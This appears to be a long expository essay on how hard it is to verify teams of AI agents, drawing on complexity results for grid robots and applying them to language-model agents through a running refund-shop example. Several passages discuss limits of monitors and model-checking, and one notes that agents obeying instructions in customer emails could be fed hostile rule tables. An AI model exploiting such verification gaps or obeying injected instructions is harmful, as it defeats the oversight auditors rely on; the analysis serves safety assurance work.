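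The proof uses a game about tiling a board, with rules about which tiles may lie next to each other. Each agent is given the position of one randomly chosen square and names a tile for it. The agents lose reward if they name different tiles for the same square, or tiles that break the rules on neighbouring squares. Because neither knows which square the other has, they can be sure of avoiding a loss only if they have agreed in advance on a valid tiling of the whole board. On a board with a trillion squares, an agent needs only 40 bits to learn its position, but the agreed plan must specify a tile for every square. Two payment agents with separate queues would face a similar problem if they had to treat duplicate claims consistently without seeing each other's queue.

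Giving the agents a definite goal to reach doesn't make the problem easier, according to *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011). If neither agent's actions affect what happens to the other or what the other observes, and their observations together reveal the state, the problem becomes easier, though still NP-complete. Without a limit on the number of steps, the general problem is undecidable, but *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* gives a method for getting within any chosen margin of the best reward in finite time.

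The higher difficulty comes partly from the designer's freedom, as well as from uncertainty and partial views. Bernstein and colleagues let the designer write any policy, while Wareham limits the designer to a library. Someone who picks two finished agents from a catalogue of fifty has only 2,500 ordered pairs to consider. If each agent has a modest number of internal states, a program can calculate a pair's expected reward by updating the probabilities step by step. However, the program needs a list of every state of the system, which would have 4⁴⁰ entries for the refund folder with its forty claims.

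### Buying agents from several vendors

A firm that assembles a team from several vendors is usually choosing among finished products, so Result D is the closest to its situation. Suppose it has twenty roles to fill and two suitable products for each. If P ≠ NP, no selection tool can quickly find a working mix for every customer for whom one exists, though a tool might still work well for this firm. With three roles and five products for each, there are only 125 mixes, and the firm may be able to try them all.

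The theorem isn't a reason to avoid mixed teams. Wareham reports an emerging consensus among engineers that teams of different, fairly simple agents are preferable, and his result concerns how hard it is to find such a team, not how well it works. Buying a single product for every role doesn't necessarily avoid that difficulty. If each copy reads its role from a settings file, the copies all follow the same rules, so the team is homogeneous. But the firm then has to choose the settings, which are part of the environment, and choosing an environment for identical agents is also hard in general.

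An auditor has an easier job once the firm has chosen a mix. If the agents follow fixed rules, the starting conditions are known and the number of steps has a reasonable limit, the auditor can run one simulation to see whether the mix performs the task. The auditor should be more careful about a claim that no other mix would have worked, because confirming it for a team with twenty roles could mean ruling out more than a million alternatives.

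## The view that the difficulty carries over to deployed AI agents

Language models are far more complicated than robots that follow short lists of rules on a grid. If nobody can efficiently check even the robots, it seems unlikely that anyone could efficiently check teams of language models. The robots also have advantages that real agents lack, including perfect sensors and a checker with complete information. Letting the checker use randomness would not help in general. Wareham shows that, if two widely believed conjectures hold, no fast randomised method gives the right answer with high probability for every team.

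A complicated system isn't necessarily hard to check. Hardness carries over to a larger class of systems only if that class contains the hard cases, as with the more general robot models. So the argument works only if language-model agents can do what the robots in the proofs do.

### Putting a grid robot inside a language-model agent

The robot that works alone and writes on the ground is the easiest to copy with an AI agent, because it needs no teammates or shared clock. A folder of 400 numbered files, each containing one symbol, replaces the row of squares. A short script keeps track of the current file and the machine's state. At each step, it gives the state and the current symbol to an agent whose prompt contains a rule table. Given state 3 and symbol 1, for example, the agent finds the matching row and replies "write 0, move left, enter state 5". The script carries this out and calls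 the agent again.

Predicting whether this agent will ever report success means predicting whether a Turing machine accepts within 400 squares of tape. If the number of files can vary, that problem is PSPACE-hard. Approving one prompt in advance wouldn't avoid the difficulty, because some fixed Turing machines solve PSPACE-complete problems. With such a machine, the rule table stays the same and the hard cases differ only in what the folder contains at the start. The robot counter would also carry over if each agent posted its position where the others could read it and the script made all the agents move at once.

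*Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2023) shows that a language model can serve as the agent in a similar arrangement. The model uses an external memory to simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any algorithm. The machine has only 15 states and two symbols, and the simulation works if the model carries out each instruction correctly.

Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, did without the external memory. At each step, they gave Meta's Llama 4 a fixed prompt and the first two symbols of a string. The model's output, one symbol or occasionally two, is added to the end of the string, and the first symbol is then removed. With a rule that turns "pq" into "s", for example, the string "pqr" becomes "qrs". A table of 1,857 such rules is enough to run any algorithm, and an automated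 search found a prompt that made the model apply all of them correctly. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, had already done this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and a table of 2,027 rules.

These tests establish what happens in a run of any length, because the model's input is always just the prompt and two symbols. But they depend on settings that many deployed agents don't use. Lewandowski and colleagues fixed the random seeds and had the model always output its most probable next token, so the same input always gave the same output. They also assumed that the string could grow without limit, although limited memory is enough for PSPACE-hardness.

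A deployed agent usually reads a longer and more varied context, and it may sometimes misapply a rule. If it errs once in a thousand steps, it has about a 37% chance of completing a thousand steps correctly. The script could ask it fifteen times at each step and take the majority answer. If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong about six times in 10²¹ steps. Even a run of 7 × 10¹⁸ steps, which the robot counter needs for sixty variables, would then have about a 96% chance of being free of errors. Voting wouldn't help if the model misread the same rule every time.

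The embedding is simpler for agents that can run code. A coding agent can write the robot's rules as an ordinary program and execute it exactly, even if the model itself is unreliable at following tables.

The inference therefore holds for a checker that has to handle every possible prompt and folder. The problem may be easier for a checker built only for the refund shop, since none of the shop's three prompts contains a rule table for a Turing machine. However, if the agents obey instructions in customers' emails, a customer could send them such a table. To exclude the hard cases, the auditor would have to show both that the shop never wrote such instructions and that the agents ignore them when customers send them.

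### What it costs to add agents

In *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues review 38 studies on specifying, checking and enforcing the safety of language-model agents. They argue that adding agents changes the complexity class of the checking problem, not just its size. Most of the methods they compare are forms of model checking, in which a program explores a graph of a system's possible states and tests whether a formula holds. Existing tools for agent safety include AgentSpec, AgentProof and ProbGuard.

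| Method | What it checks | Cost for one model | Cost of more agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime monitor (AgentSpec) | Each action, just before it happens | The same for every action | Not evaluated |
| Linear-time logic, one agent | Whether every run obeys a rule such as "never pay before approval" | Proportional to the model's size, but exponential in the rule's length | Does not apply |
| Branching-time logic, composed agents | Rules about possible futures, such as "it is always possible to cancel" | Polynomial in the model's size | PSPACE-complete in the size of the separate agents |
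| Strategic logic, full information | Whether some agents could force an outcome if they saw everything | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Strategic logic, partial information | The same, if each agent sees only part of the system | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Workflow check (AgentProof) | Whether a fixed flowchart of steps obeys a rule | Flowchart size times rule size | Single-agent workflows only |
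| Probabilistic logic (ProbGuard) | How likely a bad state is, in a model learned from past runs | Polynomial in the number of states | Not evaluated |

The claim about complexity classes rests on the entry for composed agents. Twenty agents with ten states each have 10²⁰ combined states, although a list of their separate states has only 200 entries. The checking time is still polynomial in the size of the combined graph, but that graph is too large to write down. If theorists keep the formula fixed and measure complexity by the length of the list instead, a measure they call program complexity, the problem is PSPACE-complete.

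This obstacle is serious, but it can arise with a single agent. One agent with a folder of forty claims also has a short description and at least 4⁴⁰ configurations, and checking the single writing robot was already PSPACE-hard. The difficulty jumps because a short description can define a huge system, and combining agents is only one way to get such a description.

The two strategic methods use alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which describes what a group of agents could force by choosing their actions well. With full information, checking takes time polynomial in the size of a list of every combination of moves, so it can still be slow when there are many agents. Twenty agents with two moves each have 1,048,576 combinations in every state. A richer version, ATL*, takes doubly exponential time even with full information.

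Dantas and colleagues consider partial information the realistic case, since language-model agents usually can't see one another's internal reasoning. But the undecidability result also assumes perfect recall, so an agent's choice may depend on everything it has observed. A deployed agent has a finite context window and finite storage. A fixed memory limit allows only finitely many strategies, so a program could in principle try them all.

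Most auditors want to know what particular agents with particular prompts will do. The strategic question is instead whether suitable strategies exist at all. That is closer to team design, which was already known to be undecidable when agents have partial views and there is no step limit. The strategic question becomes relevant to an audit if an attacker might take over some of the agents and choose their behaviour.

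There is little practical evidence on whether the difficulty carries over to deployed agents. None of the 38 studies applied the composed or strategic methods to language-model agents. Only two verified multi-agent systems, and both first merged the agents into a single automaton. Even for one agent, the linear-time check handled plans of only 5 to 30 actions. AgentProof checked graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in less than a second, but it needs the whole workflow in advance, and many agents choose each step as they go.

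### Unlimited memory and unlimited time

Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) prove in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* that checking can be undecidable even with a single neural agent. Their agent is a recurrent network, whose memory is a list of numbers carried from each step to the next. The environment only copies the agent's last action, and the agent observes the copy perfectly. The undecidable question is whether one of the agent's outputs will ever exceed a given threshold. The proof relies on earlier results showing that recurrent networks can simulate any Turing machine.

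Such a network can store an entire tape in one number. For example, 0.101 can represent the symbols 1, 0, 1. The network adds another 1 at the front by dividing by ten and adding 0.1, which gives 0.1101. It removes that 1 by multiplying by ten and subtracting 1. A longer tape needs more decimal places, so the proof requires numbers of unlimited precision as well as unlimited time.

Real hardware provides neither. A memory of 64 numbers, each 32 bits long, has at most 2²⁰⁴⁸ possible contents. With finite memory and a finite environment, the obstacle is running time rather than undecidability.

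Hosseini and colleagues prove that checking is decidable for questions about a fixed number of steps, and they offer two methods. Bound propagation calculates a range for each number at each step, which is fast but can make the ranges too wide. In their small example, a network's output is always 0, but the calculated upper limit rises from 1 to 2 to 3 over three steps. The method can confirm that the output is at most 2 after two steps, but returns "unknown" after three. Mixed-integer linear programming finds the exact answer but takes longer.

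To check behaviour over an unlimited period, the program looks for a loop or for a set of safe states that the system can never leave, and returns "unknown" if it finds neither. With a network of two 16-unit layers, it proved in under 12 seconds that a cart would keep a pole balanced forever. With a single layer of 32 units, two of four similar checks did not finish within the 10,000 seconds allowed. For a simulated lunar lander, checking three steps ahead took less than 15 seconds, while checking ten steps ahead took between six and ten minutes. Language models have billions of parameters, so this growth in running time is a more relevant warning for auditors than the undecidability theorem.

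Programs that agents write raise the same issue, even when they contain no neural network. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) imagines a gatekeeper that must decide whether each program may run, and one of its rules is that a program must never open a certain safe. Suppose a program searches for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and opens the safe only if it finds one. The program obeys this rule exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was an open problem when he wrote.

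An agent can write "solve this puzzle, then open the safe" for any puzzle. Such a program is harmless only if its search for a solution never ends, so a gatekeeper that could certify every harmless program could solve the halting problem. Watching a program can prove that it has broken the rule, but not that it never will. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, however, Pérez-Acle found that the difficulty came from adversarial programs rather than typical ones. The difficulty therefore matters more for guarding against a hostile agent than for finding ordinary mistakes.

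Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues much more broadly that no algorithm can certify that systems able to run any computation and rewrite themselves will stay safe. One of his main tools is Rice's theorem, which rules out any algorithm that decides, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. He accepts that checking one fixed, finite system at one moment is possible in principle, though perhaps not in a reasonable time. He also argues that another AI system couldn't do the certifying, because a supervisor able to audit a general system would have to be general itself and would need its own supervisor, without end.

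Rice's theorem doesn't support all of this. As with the hardness results, it may still be possible to prove that a particular program is safe, even one that rewrites itself in a restricted way. If a system has to supply a safety proof with each change, its supervisor doesn't need to be as capable as the system, because a small, fixed program can check a proof line by line. However, a cautious supervisor will reject some harmless changes because nobody has found a proof for them.

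### Agents that are safe apart and unsafe together

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) examines what agents are able to do, rather than predicting what they will do. In its central example, having two capabilities, u₁ and u₂, makes it possible to obtain a third, f, which is forbidden. An agent with only u₁ can't obtain f, and neither can an agent with only u₂, but the two can if they work together.

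In the refund shop, u₁ could be permission to file claims and u₂ permission to edit the order records. An agent that can only file claims might invent one, but the checking agent would find no matching order and reject it. An agent that can only edit the records could invent an order, but nobody would claim a refund for it. Together, the two agents could get a refund for a purchase that never happened.

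Spera infers that checking components one at a time can't guarantee the safety of the whole. He also examined 900 recorded tasks from two public benchmarks and found that 42.6% included a step that needed several capabilities at once. This figure doesn't measure how often such steps are dangerous.

Spera gives a fast algorithm for working out what the agents can do together. For each rule, the algorithm counts the required capabilities that are still missing. In the example, the count starts at two, falls to one when the algorithm adds u₁ to its list of reachable capabilities, and reaches zero when it adds u₂. The algorithm then adds f. Nothing leaves the list, so each capability is added at most once, and the running time grows only in proportion to the total size of the rules. The theorem is a reason to examine the team as a whole, and in this model an auditor who knows the rules and everyone's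 permissions can quickly find out whether the team could reach anything forbidden.

Spera does claim that it is coNP-complete to decide whether a given set of capabilities is a minimal unsafe set, one that is unsafe but would become safe if it lost any one member. But the same fast algorithm can decide this if it is run once on the whole set and once with each member left out, which takes 51 runs for fifty capabilities. The problem can therefore be solved in polynomial time, and it could be coNP-complete only if P = NP. Listing every minimal unsafe set can take exponential time, because there may be exponentially many, but an auditor checking one particular team doesn't need the list.

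His own example contradicts another of his theorems, which states that each new capability adds less as a system gains more of them. In the example, adding u₂ to an empty list gains one capability, but adding it to a list that already contains u₁ gains two.

Spera's model is easy to check because it leaves out much of what made the robots hard to verify. Capabilities in the model only accumulate, whereas marks on the ground and claims in a folder can change back and forth. The model would also miss the shop's double refund, because the payment agent is allowed to pay refunds but mistakenly pays the same one twice.

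### Whether one model can check another

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations On Some Basic Limitations of Transformer-Based Language Models*, argue that having a second model check the first one's work, as companies often do, can't work in general for hard tasks. A transformer, the network behind most language models, performs roughly N² × d operations on an input of N tokens, where d is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token, so the amount of work depends on the input's length and not on its difficulty. A small Llama model performed 109,243,372,873 operations on any input of 17 tokens, whether it was a request to explain renewable energy or an algebra puzzle. They conclude that a model can't reliably carry out a task that needs more work than this limit allows, and that a second model with the same limit can't reliably check the result.

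Their example of a hard check is the travelling salesperson problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. A checker that had to compare a proposed route through 20 cities with every alternative would consider about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes.

However, the limit applies to a single pass through the network, which produces one token. A model that writes out intermediate steps performs another pass for each token and can read what it wrote earlier. Lewandowski and colleagues showed that enough passes can carry out any algorithm. Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models, which write many such steps before answering, avoid the problem. Their stronger reason is that models can usually write far fewer tokens than the hardest tasks would require. They also argue that each pass is still limited, but ordinary computers solve hard problems by performing many operations that are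 each limited too.

One of their examples doesn't exceed the limit even in a single pass. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices by the schoolbook method takes about n³ multiplications, which they treat as too much work for large n. But a prompt containing both matrices has a length N of at least 2n² tokens, so N² is at least 4n⁴, which grows faster than n³.

A checker with tools doesn't have to compare every route. It can run a standard program that finds the shortest route by building up the best partial routes and reusing them. For 20 cities this takes about 400 million steps, which is less than a second on a computer that performs a billion steps a second. Comparing every route, at one route per step, would take the same computer nearly two years. The program still needs exponential time, and with 60 cities it would take about 4 × 10²¹ steps, or more than 100,000 years.

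Whether checking is easier than finding depends on the claim. If the claim is that a route is shorter than 500 kilometres, the second model only has to add up 20 distances, however hard the route was for the first model to find. If the claim is that no shorter route exists, no known kind of evidence is always short enough to check quickly. Sikka and Sikka chose this harder kind of claim, and auditors face it too when they want to show that no sequence of emails can make a team pay twice.

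Sikka and Sikka acknowledge that several models working together can do more than one, so their argument doesn't limit what a team of checkers can do. Pérez-Acle proves a firmer version that applies to every kind of checker. Even if each program has a time limit, a checker that is always right must spend nearly that whole limit on some programs. In the worst case, checking a program takes about as long as running it, which may be practical if the limit is short.

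## The view that bounded runs change the problem

Developers usually cap the steps, tokens or minutes a deployed agent may use. The robot teams in Wareham's proof about verification have no such cap, and they need exponentially many steps. This difference is the best reason to doubt that his theorem applies to deployed agents as it stands.

### Running the team until it must stop

Wareham's step bound allows the small robot counter with sixty variables about 154 million steps. The counter needs about six steps per reading, so it gets through about 26 million of its 1.15 × 10¹⁸ readings before it has to stop. Running the team shows whether the evaluator moves in that time, and takes less than a second at a billion steps a second. The counter can get through every reading within the bound only if the formula has twenty variables or fewer, and such formulas are easy to solve.

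Wareham applies the bound only to his design problems, but the simulation in his proof of Result C also shows that bounded verification can be done in polynomial time, since the number of steps is polynomial and each takes polynomial time to simulate. The method works for mixed teams, robots with many states and robots that write, so it removes the difficulty in both earlier proofs.

Stewart's *The complexity of achievement and maintenance problems in agent-based systems* (2003) studies agents that may take at most b actions. Its results imply that checking a deterministic system up to that limit is P-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems in P. Theorists believe that splitting the work among many computers can't make solving these problems much faster. So an auditor with a thousand machines can check a thousand runs at once, but may be unable to check one long run much faster.

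The check covers only what happens before the limit. If nothing stops the real team after 500 actions, it could still pay a refund twice on action 501. *OpenCollab* (2026), a framework for teams of coding agents, enforces its limits in the software that calls the model. Before each call, it checks the session's step limit, its limit on repeated tool calls and its token allowance, and stops the session if it has reached any of them.

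A vendor's assurance that every run eventually ends is much weaker than a step bound. The sixty-variable counter, for example, eventually stops, but only after about 7 × 10¹⁸ steps. *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems* (2025) notes that researchers in formal verification usually use "finite-horizon" for runs that are finite but have no definite bound.

### One environment or all of them

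Simulation can answer a question about yesterday's forty emails, but an auditor who has to approve the refund shop for next year doesn't know what customers will write. Laurence, Dunne and Wooldridge (2003), in *On the Computational Complexity of Designing Bounded Agents*, explain that checking one run is enough in a deterministic environment, where an agent has only one, but that every possible run has to succeed if the environment can respond in several ways.

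To put this into Wareham's model, suppose the map leaves some squares open, each with two possible types. It is then coNP-complete to decide whether the team reaches its target within the step bound on every map that fits. The proof below is a derivation from Wareham's model, not a published theorem.

The problem is in coNP because a single bad map is enough to confirm a no-answer. Anyone can fill in the open squares and run the team up to the bound. To show that the problem is also coNP-hard, we can translate a formula into a grid with one robot. For the four-clause formula from the first section, the grid has two rows, with north at the top:

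| obstacle | obstacle | obstacle | exit | exit | exit | exit | target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | y | z | clause 1 | clause 2 | clause 3 | clause 4 | end |

The squares for x, y and z are the open ones, and each may be "true" or "false". The robot has one state and starts on the first clause square. On a clause square, it senses the three variables in that clause. It moves east if the clause contains a true term and north if it doesn't. On an exit square it moves east, and on the end or target square it stays put.

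If some clause has no true term, the robot leaves the lower row at that clause and walks along the exit squares to the target. If every clause has a true term, the robot walks past all the clauses and stays on the end square forever. So it fails exactly on the maps that satisfy the formula, and succeeds on every map exactly when the formula has no solution. A fast method for checking all maps would therefore also quickly determine whether a given formula has a solution.

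A successful robot makes only five moves, one more than the number of clauses, while the step bound for this grid is 49,130. The proof does not depend on sensing from a distance. A robot that senses only its own square can walk along the variables once for each clause, if it has enough states to remember its place and whether it has found a true term.

With the four clauses, the robot fails on four of the eight maps. With the seven clauses that left only one solution, it fails only when x, y and z are all true, so someone who tried the other seven maps would see no failures.

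Stewart proved a similar theorem for a fixed agent in an unpredictable environment. Deciding whether every run of at most b actions reaches a goal is coNP-complete if the environment has at least three states. With two states, one of which is the goal, a run that fails must stay in the other state, so the checker has only one run to follow. Researchers in automated planning face the same difficulty with conformant plans, which are lists of actions that must work from every possible starting state. *Compiling Uncertainty Away in Conformant Planning Problems with Bounded Width* (2014) notes that checking such a plan remains hard even if its length is polynomial.

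Suppose each of the forty emails the refund shop will receive tomorrow either makes a new request or repeats an old one. That gives 2⁴⁰ possible environments, about 1.1 trillion. Checking them all at 1,000 runs a second would take roughly 35 years, and one more email would double the time. But if emails about different orders can't affect one another, testing each order separately is enough.

The step bound still helps, because it lowers the difficulty from PSPACE-complete to coNP-complete. Stewart observes that satisfiability solvers work well on quite large practical cases, but he considers PSPACE-complete problems beyond them. Searching for a bad set of emails is in NP once the run is bounded, so an auditor could translate the search into a formula and give it to such a solver. This is realistic for agents with short lists of rules, but the formula would be enormous for a language model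 with billions of parameters.

Unpredictable environments also make it harder to choose agents. Laurence and colleagues show that choosing an agent that reacts only to the current state is NP-complete in a deterministic environment and Σ₂ᵖ-complete in an unpredictable one. Problems in Σ₂ᵖ have the form "is there a choice that works against every response?" A firm that guessed the right agent would still have to solve a coNP problem to confirm the guess.

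### Scheduling, chance and attackers

Suppose the shop's engineers try to prevent double refunds by making the intake agent search the folder for an order number before it files a claim. On a busy day they run two copies of this agent, and a customer's two emails about the same order go to different copies. If both copies search before either files, neither finds a claim and both file one. The two searches and two filings can happen in six orders, and four of these create a duplicate.

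*On the Complexity of Bounded Context Switching* (Chini, Kolberg and colleagues, 2016) studies this kind of failure in programs that share memory. A context switch happens when the computer pauses one program and continues another. It is NP-complete to decide whether any schedule with a limited number of switches causes a failure, so it is coNP-complete to show that none does. The duplicate claim needs only two switches, one after the first copy searches and another after the second copy searches and files. The first copy then files as well.

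Limiting the number of switches between agents makes the search for errors much smaller. Three agents with ten actions each can take turns in about 5.6 trillion orders, but only 168 of these have three switches or fewer. Trying those 168 may find an error, though it can't rule out errors that need more switches. Chini and colleagues' algorithm takes time roughly proportional to (2m)^s, where m is the memory size and s is the number of switches. Their evidence that no method could be much faster depended on the exponential time hypothesis, so it no longer holds.

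Language models add chance, because they usually pick each word at random from a range of likely ones. If the auditor can't accept any possibility of a double refund, the model's possible outputs are just more unknowns, and the problem stays in coNP. If a small risk is acceptable, the auditor wants to know whether the probability of success exceeds some threshold. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (1998), proved that this is PP-complete for a plan of limited length, if the environment's description lists its variables rather than all its states. PP contains both NP and coNP and lies within PSPACE. Its standard problem is deciding whether more than half of all assignments satisfy a formula.

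The connection can again be derived from the grid above. Suppose a language model sets each variable square to "true" or "false" with equal probability, and clauses may have any length. The probability that the robot fails is the fraction of assignments that satisfy the formula. Deciding whether it fails more than half the time therefore decides whether more than half of the assignments satisfy the formula, which is the standard PP problem. An auditor who needs only an estimate can sample runs instead.

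A plan's success can also depend on both chance and scheduling. Littman and colleagues describe a plan to build a sand castle, with three attempts at digging a moat and two at erecting the castle. The steps can be carried out in two orders, which succeed with probabilities of 65.6% and 67.2%. Checking that even the worst order is likely enough to succeed is coNP^PP-complete, which means roughly that it would be a coNP problem for a checker that could solve any PP problem in one step.

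An attacker may watch the agents and adapt. This adds nothing if the agents are deterministic and the auditor already considers every possible sequence of emails, because the agents would respond the same way to the same emails chosen in advance. Adapting helps against agents with random outputs, because the attacker can wait for a favourable mistake and build on it. Littman and colleagues report that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether a planner who always sees the current state can reach a goal with a given probability in a polynomial number of steps. If we treat the attacker as the planner and a double refund as the goal, the result carries over to the audit. This is also a derivation, and it assumes the attacker can see everything. The step bound still helps against such an attacker. Without it, the planner's problem is EXP-complete, so it is among the hardest problems solvable in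 exponential time and has no polynomial-time method.

Stewart proves PSPACE-completeness without chance by letting the agent's side make choices as well. The problem is then whether some agent could reach its goal whatever the environment does, and it is PSPACE-complete even with three environment states and two possible actions. An auditor would face this problem when asking whether any agents could defend the shop, rather than whether its present agents are safe.

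### What one simulated run costs

The agents in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) wrote programs for finite element analysis, a method of engineering simulation. Each trial had a budget of two million tokens and two hours, and each agent could take 200 steps. When a second agent tested the first one's code, the two shared the tokens and time but not the steps.

Simulating such a run means calling the model again, so it costs about as much as the original. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, lists both models at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Two million tokens would therefore cost between $16 and $80, before any discount for reused input. That is cheap for one environment, but a thousand would cost between $16,000 and $80,000, and all 1.1 trillion would cost at least $17 trillion. The 35-year figure is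 also optimistic, because finishing 1,000 two-hour runs every second would require 7.2 million simultaneous runs.

Some runs are much longer. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a comparison that used coding sessions of up to 100 million tokens, which would cost between $800 and $4,000 each at the same prices. It recommends measuring length in tokens, because several agents working in parallel can do more in two hours than one agent can. An auditor therefore can't work out from a time limit alone how much there is to simulate. Developers also have a reason to keep sessions short. In the same comparison, the agents at first improved faster than repeated independent attempts would have, but fell behind as the sessions grew.

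Other agents have no overall limit. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) is a guide to agents that "run indefinitely" and decide when to act across many sessions. In *Prime Agent* (2026), limits on turns, tokens and time stop a run, but the agent's goal can carry over into later runs, and a timer can start new turns on a schedule. The system does count the work of any helper sessions an agent starts, so an agent can't hide work by delegating it. But limits on each session don't bound the total length unless the number of sessions is also limited.

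### Memory that outlasts a run

In the experiments in *Is this machine playing?* (2026), a program restarted each agent's session every hour because agents tended to fall into idle loops after a few hours. Five minutes before each restart, the program prompted the agent to update its memory files, which it could read in the next session. When an agent said it had finished, the program prompted it to continue. The agents worked for tens of hours in sessions of no more than one hour.

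The robot that writes on the ground could do the same. Suppose it must stop after 500 steps, but its marks stay on the squares and it saves its position and state in a file, so the next session can continue from there. Each session is easy to simulate, but together the sessions can carry out the exponentially long computation from the earlier proof. From this we can also derive that deciding whether any future session will complete the task is PSPACE-hard.

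Stewart considers runs of up to 2ᵇ actions for tasks that an agent must keep up for a long time, such as "never pay twice". Checking a fixed agent in an unpredictable environment is then co-NEXPTIME-complete, so no polynomial-time method exists, whether or not P equals NP. Without a limit on the length of runs, such problems are undecidable in general. However, Stewart's environments can respond to the whole history of a run, which may grow without limit. If the agents and their environment have only a fixed amount of storage, the problem is decidable even when runs are unbounded.

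A cap on memory makes the number of possible memories finite, but not necessarily small. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), in which agents run a simulated business for a year, lets an agent keep at most 20 notes outside its context window. Even if each note could contain only one of a hundred messages, there would be 10⁴⁰ possible sets of notes.

The refund shop's original mistake also spans more than one run. If an auditor checks Monday's and Wednesday's emails separately, starting from an empty folder each time, the shop pays the customer once in each check and passes both. The customer has still received two refunds. Erasing the agents' memory each night wouldn't help, because Monday's payment has already left the bank and a repaired intake agent would need the erased record to recognise the second request.

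*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) distinguishes between an agent's memory, lasting changes to its environment, and lasting permissions. A payment agent that remembers nothing can still do damage in every later session if it keeps its permission to pay. The evidence the paper reviews is much stronger for agents that complete limited tasks than for agents that manage obligations over weeks or months.

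An auditor can sometimes avoid simulating the whole sequence of runs. For the shop, the auditor could choose a condition such as "each order has at most one claim, and every claim that the shop has paid is marked paid", then check that a day's run from any folder meeting this condition pays no order twice and leaves the condition true. If so, the same holds for any number of days. With fixed rules and a daily step limit, this check is in coNP, even though the sequence of days has no limit. The check may reject a safe team, because some folders it covers might never occur.

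The original shop fails this check because a repeated request creates a second claim for the same order. The repaired shop, with a single intake agent, passes only if paying a claim and marking it paid count as one action. Otherwise the 500-action limit could stop the run between the two, and the next day's run would pay the claim again.

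## Restrictions that make teams of simple agents checkable

A step bound makes a run easy to check by limiting how long the team works. Limiting the team's size and what it can change has a similar effect even without a time limit, because a small team in a nearly fixed environment soon runs out of new configurations. Wareham expects fast methods to come from restrictions like these, and suggests looking for ones that "break" his reductions, such as limits on the structures that agents encounter.

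### Few robots and few changes

A robot in Wareham's model stands on one of |E| squares and is in one of |Q| states, so a team of |T| robots has at most (|E| × |Q|)^|T| arrangements. Each square has one of |E_T| types. Multiplying the robots' arrangements by the possible environments gives an upper limit on the number of configurations:

(|E| × |Q|)^|T| × |E_T|^|E|

With 400 squares of two possible types, the second factor is about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰, even if there is only one robot. But suppose the team may change squares at most c times. Between changes, only the robots' positions and states vary. If an arrangement of robots recurs before the next change, the team is in a loop and will never change anything again. A simulation can therefore stop after (c + 1) × (|E| × |Q|)^|T| steps. If |T| is fixed, and c is either fixed or grows at most polynomially with the grid, this is a polynomial in the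 size of the environment and the number of states.

One robot with one state, on 400 squares that it can't change, must repeat itself within 400 steps. Four such robots may take up to 25.6 billion steps to repeat, which a computer can simulate in 26 seconds at a billion steps a second. Six could take 47 days to simulate. Thirty have about 10⁷⁸ arrangements, so counting no longer guarantees that the check is feasible. But a large number of arrangements doesn't prove the check is hard, as the cable network with its 10²³ possible layouts showed.

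The earlier hardness proofs show that both limits are necessary. If only the number of changes is fixed, team verification remains NP-hard, because Wareham's robot counter never changes a square but needs more robots for longer formulas. If only the team size is fixed, the problem remains PSPACE-hard, because a single robot can imitate a Turing machine when there is no limit on how often it writes.

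The refund shop would meet both limits if its claims could only move forward. The agents file each claim once, approve or reject it once, and pay it at most once, so forty claims allow at most 120 changes. If each of the three agents has ten internal states and works on one of the forty claims at a time, each agent has 400 possible situations, like a one-state robot on 400 squares. With fixed rules and one known set of emails, the team must finish or start repeating itself within 121 × 400³ steps, which is about 7.7 billion, or eight seconds of simulation. This guarantee would not hold if the agents could reopen claims without limit.

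### Small libraries and small teams

The team size is the exponent in this count, so each additional one-state robot can multiply the work by 400. Theorists often look for a stronger guarantee, fixed-parameter tractability. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some algorithm solves it in time f(k) × nᶜ, where n is the input size, k stands for the quantities that are supposed to be small, and the exponent c doesn't depend on k. With k = 10 and n = 400, an algorithm that takes 2ᵏ × n steps needs 409,600, while one that takes nᵏ steps needs about 10²⁶.

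Wareham and Vardy applied this standard to four design problems, with a step bound on every run. Their main results for robots that see types of squares are:

| Design problem | Tractable when these are small together | Still intractable when these are small together |
|---|---|---|
| Build a controller from a library of rules | States; rules in the library | Robots; states; rules per state; length of conditions; sensing radius |
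| Choose a team from a library of robots | Robots on the team; robots in the library | Robots on the team; kinds of robot; states; length of conditions; sensing radius |
| Choose a team, with the library's size unrestricted | Robots on the team; states; sensing radius; types of square | As above |
| Design an environment for a given team | Squares; types of square | Robots; states; rules per state; types of square |
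| Choose a team and an environment | Robots in the library; squares; types of square | Robots on the team; states; rules per state; sensing radius; robots in the library; squares |

Most of the intractability results assume the conjecture FPT ≠ W[1], which is stronger than P ≠ NP. The result for designing an environment assumes only P ≠ NP, because the proof uses a single robot with one state, two rules and five types of square.

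The last column shows how many simplifications can fail to help. One reason is that difficulty can move from one part of a robot to another. For example, the rules "on v1, move east" and "on v2, move east" can become a single rule, "on v1 or v2, move east". A designer who limits either the number of rules or their length may therefore just increase the other. Wareham and Vardy used this trade-off in several proofs.

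Choosing a team shows what "small together" means. If a designer has to fill ten places from a library of five agents, there are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, possible teams. At a thousandth of a second per simulation, testing all of them takes less than three hours. With a hundred places, there are about 8 × 10⁶⁹ possible teams, too many for any computer to test.

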